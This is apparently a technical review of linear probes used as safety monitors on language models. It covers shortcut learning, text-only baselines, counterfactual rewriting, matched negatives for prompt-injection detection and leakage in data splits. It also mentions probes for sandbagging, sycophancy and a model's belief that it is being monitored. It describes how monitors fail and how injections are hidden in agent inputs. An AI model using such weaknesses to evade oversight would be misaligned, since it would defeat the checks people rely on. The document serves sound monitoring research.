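For the first of these tests, the team trained probes on Alpaca plus one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested the probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly, a collection of ordinary requests. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
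|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The same probes were at least 98.8% accurate on prompts from their own training sources. Grammar may have contributed to the collapse. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe could learn to classify questions as harmful and instructions, including AdvBench's, as safe. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains questions and the probes classified most of its prompts correctly.

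These figures are also hard to interpret because each test set contains only one class. On a set of harmful prompts, accuracy is simply the share that the probe flags, and it can be low for two very different reasons. In this invented example, both probes flag a prompt if its score is above 0.5:

| | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
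| Probe A | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Probe B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0% | 0.5 |

Probe A ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so lowering its threshold to 0.25 would classify them all correctly. No threshold would help probe B. Both probes get 0% accuracy on the harmful prompts and 100% on the harmless ones, so accuracy on each set cannot distinguish a misplaced threshold from a poor ranking.

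At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 42.8% of HarmBench. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) ranked each harmful test set against one shared pool of benign prompts, and its plain probe on the same model had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench. The comparison is loose because the two probes had different training data, but it suggests that a probe can miss more than half of the harmful prompts at a fixed threshold and still usually rank harmful prompts above benign ones.

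Wang and colleagues reported accuracy, although they could have calculated an AUC in the same way, using Dolly as the benign pool. Their results show that the probes would be useless as monitors at their original thresholds, but not how well the probes ranked unfamiliar prompts. A misplaced threshold is still a serious fault in a monitor, because finding a better one requires labelled prompts from the new source.

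### Harmless prompts that sound like harmful ones

Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their grammar or length. It replaced dangerous words with harmless ones of similar sound or spelling. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave these cleaned prompts to probes trained on the original collections.

Changing a few words had made the prompts harmless, but the probes classified only 8–37% of the cleaned versions as harmless, depending on the model and the collection. They flagged the rest as harmful, along with nearly all the originals.

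To check whether phrasing was responsible, the team had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, changing their sentence structure but keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows the results for three models, with AdvBench and HarmBench as the harmful collections and Alpaca as the harmless one.

| Model | Originals correctly flagged | Cleaned prompts correctly passed | Paraphrases correctly passed |
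|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6–99.0% | 24.4–24.5% | 82.7–90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3–99.5% | 20.6–21.0% | 96.0–98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4–36.5% | 99.8–100.0% |

The cleaned prompts and their paraphrases have roughly the same meaning, so the difference must come mostly from wording. This is the best evidence in the study that phrasing alone can trigger a probe. However, a language model wrote both the paraphrases and Alpaca, so part of the recovery could come from paraphrasing having moved the prompts towards the style of the harmless class. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have made the test more complete. If the probes then classified those as safe, phrasing would clearly affect their output more than meaning does.

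Individual words can also trigger probes. On XSTest's safe prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process, the false alarm rate was 40–80%. The harmless half of the training data was ordinary requests, which did little to teach the probes that "kill" can be innocent. Adding matched negatives, harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, would help teach this.

The problem did not depend much on the layer or on safety training. Probes on the first layer of three models were 94–98% accurate on familiar prompts but flagged only 23–33% of AdvBench when it was unfamiliar. Probes on base models were 99.2–99.6% accurate on familiar prompts, about the same as for the chat versions, so a probe can score highly on this kind of dataset even if the model has not learned to refuse.

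Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts directly, without a probe, and they were right on at least 96.5% of each of four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. David and Fomin followed the user's prompt with an instruction to classify it, and applied the probe to the activation at the end of that instruction. For Llama, the probe's AUC on HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. An instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" gave almost the same average gain as one with "malicious" and "benign". A probe may therefore be able to read less information about harm from the activations at the end of an ordinary prompt than the model can produce when asked to classify that prompt.

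### Probes that beat the words

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes used activations from four base models, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Tsatsos divided the 450 prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to contrast with them. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, so it could not succeed by memorizing, for example, which questions about killing were safe.

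The best text-only classifier on the same groups counted sequences of three to five characters and had an AUC of 0.728. One that counted single words had an AUC of 0.679. The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the best text classifier in every group for every model.

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on OR-Bench, using 1,319 harmless prompts from the hard subset, which only sound dangerous, and 655 harmful prompts from the toxic set. The last two columns show the share of each group that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

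| | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The probes outperformed the text by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, where the confidence intervals overlapped for Llama. The probes flagged at most 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the false alarms came from prompts that sounded harmful.

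Some of these flags might be correct for a probe meant to predict refusals, since every prompt in the hard subset had already drawn refusals from several models. Tsatsos used labels for what a model should refuse and did not record any model's responses, so the results cannot show which of these prompts the probed models would have refused.

Thresholds did not carry over between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Differences between the datasets probably explain part of this drop. The probes had also trained on the XSTest prompts, and a classifier with thousands of weights and 450 examples tends to give its training examples more extreme scores than new ones. If Tsatsos used those scores to set the threshold, it would have been too high for new prompts, even from the same source.

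The text classifier was also at a disadvantage because it learned from about 400 prompts and had no information about words that did not appear in them, while the language models had learned word meanings from a vast amount of text. Lee and Kondor's word counter improved from an AUC of 0.84 with 500 labelled toxicity examples to 0.90 with about 5,000. Some of the probes' advantage on XSTest may therefore come from general information about word meanings rather than anything specific to harm.

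### What the two studies support

Both studies found that vocabulary and phrasing account for part of what probes detect, and that probes score lower on prompts from other sources. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn surface patterns. Their conclusion is fair for probes trained on pairs of collections that surface patterns alone could separate, but too strong for all probes, because Tsatsos's probes detected something on XSTest that the text classifiers missed. Training data may explain the difference, but neither study trained probes on both kinds of data and compared them on the same test.

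Llorente-Saguer's results are more favourable to probes than those of either study. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, probes trained on just 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, without final punctuation, had an average AUC of 0.961 at separating HarmBench from Alpaca. AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set, which may explain the contrast with the near-total failures on HarmBench described above. HarmBench is also partly derived from AdvBench, so the test was not entirely independent.

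Llorente-Saguer's probes scored even higher (0.979) when XSTest's safe prompts replaced Alpaca, although we would expect those prompts to be harder to tell from harmful ones. Most of the safe prompts are questions, whereas the harmful ones are largely instructions, so the probes may again have benefited from phrasing. A test against XSTest's own unsafe prompts would have removed that advantage.

The same study has some of the clearest evidence that such probes don't need to detect refusal. Four of the 12 models were versions that other developers had altered so that they largely stopped refusing. The probes' AUCs on these four were within 0.003 of those on the ordinary chat models.

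### Removing the cues

Researchers can also test for a shortcut by deleting it and checking whether the probe's score falls. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered its probes' AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUC below 0.10 means that the probe scored the harmful prompt higher in fewer than one in ten pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe that couldn't detect harm would have an AUC of about 0.5. Reversing this probe's scores would give an AUC above 0.90, so the altered prompts still contained a strong signal, but the probe used it to rank them in the wrong order.

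Suppose, for example, that a probe adds 3 points for "explosive" and subtracts 1 for "explain", and that every harmful prompt contains both words while the harmless prompts contain neither. Harmful prompts score 2 and harmless ones 0, so the AUC is 1. Deleting "explosive" lowers the harmful prompts' score to −1, below the harmless prompts' 0, so the AUC falls to 0. The probe depended on the deleted word, but the new AUC also depends on the words that remain.

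Some researchers report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. Llorente-Saguer did this for methods that find a direction without using labels, because those methods don't determine which end means "harmful". Doing the same for a trained probe would turn an AUC of 0.10 into 0.90 and hide the failure, since the scores of a monitor in use cannot be reversed afterwards to match the correct labels.

The abstract of *The Illusion of Intent* does not name the deleted words, the models or the number of prompts, or say whether the researchers deleted words from both classes. The figure is good evidence that some probes depend heavily on keywords, but without these details it does not show how common the problem is. The researchers also propose training on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent, which they have tried only in a pilot.

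A similar audit, published as a forum post, found that a probe relied on a single tag. The author had trained the probe to detect whether a model believed someone was monitoring it. The probe had an AUC of 1.00. Removing the tag from the system prompt reduced this to 0.50, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length made almost no difference. The post describes the procedure in more detail than the abstract above, and the author has released code, but this is one person's work on one kind of probe and has not been peer reviewed.

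The audit's result also has two possible explanations. The tag was the model's source of information about whether it was being monitored, so deleting it would remove any belief about monitoring along with the text. We would expect a fall to 0.50 whether the probe was detecting the tag itself or a belief that the tag had produced. Giving the model the same information in different words would distinguish these explanations. If the probe still worked, it would be detecting something more general than the tag.

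The same post describes a probe that passed. A refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts that shared trigger words with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a baseline of simple text statistics. The author used the test results to choose the best of five layers, so the 0.97 is slightly optimistic, but the gap between the probe and the baseline is far too large to be explained by that choice.

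Most probes probably fall between these extremes. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out text that gave away the target behaviour lowered AUC by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting. That range comes from probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), so it may not apply to refusal.

### Running a text-only baseline

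A text-only baseline costs almost nothing, since it needs no language model and trains in seconds on an ordinary computer. The usual method represents each prompt by its TF-IDF weights, which count words and give more weight to rare ones. A common form of the weight for one word in one prompt is

weight = (1 + ln c) × ln(N / n)

where c is the number of times that the word appears in the prompt, N is the number of training prompts, and n is the number that contain the word. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts, a word that appears once in a prompt gets a weight of about 5.3 if it occurs in 5 prompts and 0.7 if it occurs in 500. Logistic regression then learns from these weights exactly as a linear probe learns from activations.

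The baseline text classifier must use the same labels as the probe. If those labels record a target model's refusals, the classifier has to predict those refusals, because predicting harmfulness is a different task. The classifier also needs the same split into training and test prompts, including any groups that the researcher holds out together. The researcher should compute word weights, and any scaling of the activations, from the training prompts alone.

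One kind of text feature is not enough. On XSTest, character sequences beat single words by about 0.05 AUC, and a punctuation shortcut could escape a classifier that ignores punctuation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also trained a baseline on simple features, such as length, the number of digits and commas, and whether the prompt ends with a question mark. It measures what a probe adds as

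added accuracy = best probe accuracy − strongest baseline accuracy

and treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if this is positive. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should choose the probe's layer on separate validation prompts.

When a probe scores only slightly higher than a text-only baseline, the probe may add little, or the test may be too easy to show what it adds. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports text-only AUCs of 0.91 and 0.97 for detecting sycophantic responses from Gemma 3 12B, 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probes. With text-only AUCs this close to 1, even an excellent probe could not have scored much higher. A harder test set would leave more room for improvement. Resampling the test prompts many times and recalculating the margin each time shows whether the margin could be due to chance.

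A probe that beats word counts by a large margin is not a simple keyword counter, but it could still be responding to the topic or to how alarming the prompt sounds. Everything in the activations comes from the prompt and the model's own parameters, so the probe has no access to extra facts about the prompt. It benefits from processing that the model has already done, which may include interpreting the prompt.

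Finally, researchers should run both classifiers on at least one unseen dataset that contains both classes and takes no prompts from the training collections. The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Tsatsos's probes were tested with OR-Bench's toxic prompts as the harmful class. Their AUCs were at least 0.944 when the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, but the AUCs of the four base-model probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 when the harmless prompts sounded dangerous.

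## Rewriting prompts to break the link between style and label

Researchers can add rewritten prompts to the training data so that a cue, such as style, no longer predicts the label. This method is called counterfactual augmentation. A rewrite can keep a prompt's style and change the content that determines its label, or keep the content and change the style. Collu and colleagues used counterfactual augmentation to keep style from predicting their labels. Deleting a cue from test prompts, by contrast, can expose a shortcut only after the probe has learned it.

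### Balancing style and label

A dataset's joint distribution of style, content and label is how often each combination of the three occurs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, each of which is either a question or an instruction. Because the two classes come from different collections, 900 of the harmful prompts are questions and 900 of the harmless ones are instructions. For each prompt, a researcher then adds a rewrite with the same style and the opposite label.

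| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, before | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Instructions, before | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Questions, after | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Instructions, after | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The change lowers the accuracy of a classifier that flags every question from 90% to 50%, the same as guessing. In a classifier that adds up log ratios, the weight for "this is a question" falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, to ln(0.5 / 0.5), or 0.

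The researcher could also have rewritten each prompt in the other style and kept its label, which would have given the same counts. But the two methods affect content differently, which the table doesn't show. When the rewrite changes the content and keeps the style, a harmful and a harmless prompt may share most of their words. If only the style changes, the words that describe the harmful act still appear only in harmful prompts.

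### Edited film reviews and contrast sets

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) made the method well known. The researchers paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 film reviews, turning positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

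They then compared classifiers trained on the same number of reviews, with and without revisions. One classifier used word weights, and the other was BERT, a small language model from 2018. The table gives their accuracy on unseen original and revised reviews:

| Training data | Word weights, originals | Word weights, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
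| 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

When trained only on the original reviews, the word-based classifier was barely better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. These words describe the film's genre, so the editors kept them when they reversed the verdict. In the combined data, "horror" therefore appears in both classes and no longer predicts the label. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on the original reviews by less than two percentage points.

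In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to test data. They made small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually reversing the correct answer. An original and its altered versions form a contrast set. Models did up to 25% worse on the altered examples, although the researchers had not chosen the changes to make models fail.

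Contrast sets allow a stricter score than accuracy, called contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt that contain the same alarming word. A probe that reacts only to the word flags all 200 prompts, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets themselves, without checking a model's answers while writing. They argue that automatic rewriting is difficult because changing the correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. They also point out that a contrast set can reveal a classifier's faults, but passing one doesn't prove the classifier is sound, since no set contains every possible change.

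### Features that the edits miss

This incompleteness matters even more in training data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studies the problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, a woman stands beside two children who are eating pizza. An editor turns a true statement about the scene into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier can learn from this pair that the verb matters, but not that the number of children matters too, because "two" appears under both labels.

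They show why with a simple linear model. Let y be the label, either +1 or −1, and let x be a useful feature whose average is m when y is +1 and −m when y is −1. In the original data, the product y·x averages m. If editors reverse the label and leave x alone, y·x averages −m in the edited data. Over the two halves together, the average is

½ · m + ½ · (−m) = 0

The feature no longer correlates with the label, so the classifier gives it no weight. The genre words in the film reviews lost their weight for the same reason. Augmentation removes the correlation between the label and any feature the editors leave unchanged, whether that feature is misleading or useful. If the features they change carry only a small part of the useful information, the classifier can perform worse than it would without augmentation.

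Joshi and He also found this in practice. They trained a language model on 1,400 examples in which editors had only inserted words. It was 79% accurate on other insertions but 55% accurate on examples in which editors had added or removed a negation, compared with 69% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. Training on more kinds of edits, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

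Editing can also create new shortcuts. Crowd workers often made a statement false by adding "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with edited data.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Kaushik and colleagues found that their augmented data usually helped on reviews from other websites. In Joshi and He's experiments, augmentation helped only with fewer than about 2,000 examples, and it did not help a better-pretrained model. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data. The method is more reliable when researchers know which cue they want to remove.

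More recent methods try to address these problems. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger and more varied edits, and the resulting examples beat hand-edited reviews in some settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the word pairs that most strongly suggest a label. A language model then writes examples that contain the same pairs under a different label, until each pair appears with its original label about half the time. *CoBA* (2025) targets several biases at once and drops the requirement that edits be minimal. These methods still depend on a person or program identifying the right features to vary.

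To vary the right features of harmful prompts, rewrites need to change more than the dangerous object. *First Token Matters* (2026) gives a language model two examples of how to make a harmful prompt safe with few changes. One changes "firearms" to "tools", and the other replaces making a bomb with building a model. A probe trained on pairs like these could learn a list of dangerous objects. The pairs would give it little training in recognising harm that involves no dangerous object, such as a letter pressuring an elderly relative to change their will.

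### The style swap in the refusal dataset

Collu and colleagues gave a language model one harmful and one harmless prompt at a time. It had to return a harmless prompt in the style of the harmful one, and a harmful prompt in the style of the harmless one. An invented example with a mild offence shows the result:

| | Labelled "refusable" | Labelled "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the harmful prompt | How can I get into a cinema without paying? (original) | How can I thank a neighbour for watering my plants? (rewrite) |
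| Style of the harmless prompt | Write a short guide to getting into a cinema without paying. (rewrite) | Write a short note thanking a neighbour for watering my plants. (original) |

Each style now appears once under each label. The paper's own example works the same way, and each rewrite keeps the content of its original. However, the instructions in the appendix tell the model to create two new samples, and require only that the harmful one be illicit and violate usage policies. The model could therefore also have returned "Write a short note that forges a neighbour's signature". That prompt keeps the harmless original's style and some of its topic, but the request is new. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites were paraphrases and how many were new requests.

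The published counts also don't show whether the swap balanced the dataset. The model produced one harmless prompt for every harmful one. Suppose the filter removed nothing, so that only the minimum of 1,362 refusable prompts were rewrites. If style also perfectly separated the original classes, and every rewrite copied its target style perfectly, the harmful style would contain 3,620 refusable and 1,362 compliant prompts. Style alone would then still predict the label with about 73% accuracy.

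Style would be exactly balanced only if half of the prompts in each class were rewrites. This would require the filter and the removal of duplicates to have discarded 1,129 of the original harmful prompts, or 31%. If they discarded more, style would predict the label in the opposite direction. The paper does not give the number discarded, so the swap may have removed the style cue completely or only weakened it.

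### What remains after a style swap

Topic words can still predict the label. In the cinema example, "paying" occurs only in refusable prompts and "neighbour" only in compliant ones, so a word counter could classify all four prompts correctly without using style. Paraphrasing strengthens this cue by adding another prompt with the same topic words and label. If the swap did balance style, topic words are the most obvious remaining explanation for the high accuracy of the first-block probes.

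The rewrites can weaken that link only if they put the same topic under both labels, as pairs with shared vocabulary do. The dataset may contain some of these pairs if the model's instructions produced many new requests on harmless topics, like the forged note. Researchers who also want to separate content from the model's decision need matched sets of four prompts.

#### Traces of the rewriter

A language model rarely changes only what it is told to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when asked only to reverse a text's sentiment. Tone, length and grammar can change as well. Human edits can also be detected. In the data from Kaushik and colleagues, BERT distinguished original film reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

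Such side effects are easier to measure in images. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes 60 pairs of images that were supposed to differ only in one small area, with the change making the image unsafe when combined with a particular request. The pixels outside that area were identical in 14 pairs, but the editing software had changed something else in the other 46. Researchers can't run an equally clean check on a prompt that a model has completely reworded, because nearly every word may be different.

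If rewrites are equally common in both classes, knowing that a prompt is a rewrite reveals its label only when combined with the prompt's style. In the harmful style, originals are refusable and rewrites are compliant, and the reverse is true in the harmless style. A classifier that recognises both the style and the traces left by the rewriter could therefore work out every label without detecting harm. Kaushik and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own data. A linear probe cannot combine two separate features this way, so it can use this rule only if the activations already represent the combination. Nobody has tested whether this happened with the refusal dataset.

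Some traces may predict the label directly. A model told to write something illicit might add "illegally" or "without permission". A probe could learn to detect these phrases, which real users seldom include in harmful prompts.

Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice to cancel out the traces. They wanted to measure how much an attribute such as positive sentiment affects a reward model, a model that scores responses during training. For a text y that starts out positive, they compared

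R(rewrite of the rewrite, positive again) − R(rewrite, negative)

where R is the reward model's score. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have had their typing errors corrected, and that correction no longer affects the difference. For a prompt dataset, the equivalent would be to replace every original with a version that the model has rewritten in the other style and back again.

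The method relies on the rewriter making the same incidental changes in both directions. It would cancel out corrected spelling, but not the word "illegally" if the rewriter added it only to harmful prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses the same problem differently, by adding pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labelling them as ties, which trains the reward model to ignore those differences.

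#### Changes in meaning

Changing the style can also change what a prompt asks for. "Write a short story in which a boy gets into a cinema without paying" is an instruction, like the harmless original, but most models would write the story. If the rewriting model produced this prompt, it would still be labelled "refusable", because the filter ran before the rewriting. Models also sometimes decline to write harmful requests, as happened when Zhang, Sleight and colleagues built their dataset, and one that complies may write something milder.

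Even careful human editors make mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, had three other workers check each label, and discarded about 9% of the data. If 9% of the refusable rewrites in the refusal dataset had wrong labels, about 18 of them would be in the test set of roughly 1,500 prompts. The best probes in the first half of each model made 7 to 12 errors in total. Either the rewriting model made fewer mistakes than the crowd workers, or the probes learned to predict even the wrong labels. This comparison is only a rough guide because the tasks are so different.

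Reporting accuracy separately for original and rewritten prompts would help separate these possibilities. A stronger test would be to train a probe on the originals alone and test it on the rewrites. When Kaushik and colleagues did this with a word-based classifier trained on 1,700 film reviews, its accuracy fell from 80% to 51%. The refusal dataset's prompts and activations already exist, so the test would take only minutes of computing, provided the researchers recorded which prompts were rewrites.

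### Contrasts written by people and by scripts

XSTest's hand-written contrasts put alarming words such as "kill" in both safe and unsafe prompts, which helps explain why text-only classifiers do much worse on it than on AdvBench and Alpaca. The other words still help classifiers somewhat, since "person" after "kill" usually signals harm.

XSTest's labels come from human judgements of what a model should answer, so they have the usual limits of harmfulness labels. But people wrote the prompts with the contrast in mind, whereas Collu and colleagues describe no check that each rewrite had the intended meaning. XSTest's disadvantage is that it has only 450 prompts, compared with almost 10,000 in their dataset.

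Hand-editing at the larger scale would be expensive but possible. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision, and a sentence took about four minutes to revise. At those rates, rewriting 5,000 prompts would take about 330 hours and cost $3,250, plus the cost of checking them.

A compromise is to have a model write the contrasting prompts and people check them. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, used this method to produce a harmless counterpart for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench. The model wrote requests that were similar in topic and style but that a safety system should allow.

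Building prompts with a script can avoid the rewriter's traces altogether. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a program instead of a language model to insert a harmful request and its harmless twin into the same ten pieces of surrounding text, which come from a collection of 65 taken from public benchmarks. The text around the two requests is therefore identical, byte for byte, but the requests themselves still differ in their wording.

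### Matched negatives for prompt injection

The clearest recent measurements of the effects of matched training data come from a different problem, prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained linear probes to detect when an agent had just read an injection. They ran six open models in AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates banking, office work, messaging and travel booking.

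In the standard dataset for this task, the positive examples are moments just after the agent reads an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two classes therefore differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

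Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negatives to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A harmless look-alike keeps the formatting of the attack, including the claim to be an important message from the user, but contains an ordinary notice, such as a new meeting time. They also added other moments from conversations without attacks, and some attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label.

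They then trained the same kind of classifier on the standard data and on the expanded data. In applications seen during training, at a threshold of 0.5, the expanded data reduced false alarms on clean twins from 41–80% to 4–27% across the six models, and on harmless look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. The probes still flagged at least 90% of the plain-text attacks.

Adding one type of example at a time shows which cue each type removes. These figures are medians for the six models:

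| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Plus randomly chosen moments without attacks | 45% | 94% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins did little to prevent false alarms on look-alikes, because a probe can learn to ignore position and still react to formatting. The same number of randomly chosen clean moments helped much less than the twins, so much of the improvement came from the matching.

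The probes also did poorly on cues that the additions did not cover, as Joshi and He would predict. All the look-alikes used for training had the same format. The improved probes flagged a median of 49% of harmless notices put into two other attack formats, compared with 11% in the familiar format. Probes trained on the standard data flagged 92% in the new formats, so part of the improvement carried over.

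Detection was less reliable in applications that the probes had not seen. False alarms stayed low, with medians of 6% for clean twins and 10% for look-alikes, but the probes flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks. The same classifier trained on the standard data flagged 89%. For attacks that had actually fooled the agent, the comparison depended on how the researchers set the threshold:

| Ordinary traffic used to set the threshold | Standard data | With matched negatives |
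|---|---|---|
| From the training applications | 69% caught | 82% caught |
| From the new application | 82% caught | 74% caught |

The improved probe's detection rate also varied widely between models. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean twins, it caught 96% of attacks in new applications on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B.

Even with matched negatives, a probe may use nothing beyond the text. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a word-counting classifier on the expanded data. It separated attacks from their clean twins with a median AUC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications, while the probes' median was 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones. The word-counting classifier was worse at detecting plain-text attacks, and its threshold did not carry over well to new applications.

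These results concern injections, so they do not show how much matched negatives would help a refusal probe. Injections are easier to match than harmful requests. In a check on four of the models, inserting the attack text into the clean conversation reproduced the attacked one token for token in 85–89% of pairs. A harmful request usually has no separate piece of text that researchers can remove to make it harmless. Injections are also easier to label, because whoever builds the dataset knows which conversations contain one. To label a matched pair for refusal, researchers have to give both prompts to the target model and record whether it refuses.

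## Keeping similar prompts out of both training and test data

Rewriting adds prompts that closely resemble others in the dataset. If one version of a prompt goes into the training data and another into the test data, a probe can classify the second by having memorized the first. A random split makes this leakage almost certain. If a test prompt has three paraphrases, and each has a 70% chance of going into the training data, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. With a single paraphrase, the chance is 70%.

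*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of images of data-centre hardware, gives a formula for measuring this problem across a whole test set:

leakage rate = (test items with a group mate in training) / (all test items)

Group mates are items that the researchers have identified as near-duplicates. The rate was 0.75 for a random split of the images and 0 for a split that kept each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Keeping groups whole guarantees a rate of 0, so this result doesn't show that the groups include every near-duplicate.

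### Leakage in other fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers that documented errors in the use of machine learning across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, which affected 294 studies in total. One common mistake is to add copies of examples from a rare class before splitting the data, which puts copies of the same example in both the training and test sets. Another is to train and test on different tissue samples from the same patients, then claim that the method works on new patients.

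Kapoor and Narayanan add that such overlap is leakage only if it doesn't exist in the situation the claim is about. The right split for a refusal probe therefore depends on the researcher's claim. If the claim is that the probe works on new requests, all versions of a request should be kept together in either the training or the test data. Claiming that it works on prompts from new sources requires testing it on at least one source absent from its training data.

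*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new data on seven language tasks. In one task, a linear probe on BERT's output had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The probe made about 80% fewer errors than guessing would with a random split, but only 45% fewer on sentences from another collection of books. If guessing is right half the time, the accuracies were about 90% and 72.5%.

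Søgaard and colleagues also tried deliberately difficult splits. Testing this probe on only the longest sentences gave a figure of about 70%, and so did testing it on sentences chosen to differ as much as possible from the training data. Both figures were closer to the result on new data than the random split's was, but still much too high. They recommend using several independent test sets or, if that is impossible, several biased splits. Averaging over many random splits makes an estimate more stable but doesn't stop it from being too high.

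### Clustering the prompts

Collu and colleagues used a clustered split, which keeps groups of similar prompts on one side. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Use a language model called all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each prompt into an embedding, a vector that reflects the prompt's meaning and wording.
2. Put each prompt in its own cluster.
3. Merge the two closest clusters, and repeat until no two clusters are within a cosine distance of 0.3.
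4. Randomly assign whole clusters to the training, validation and test sets until these hold about 70%, 15% and 15% of the prompts.

Steps 2 and 3 are known as agglomerative clustering. The cosine distance between two embeddings u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

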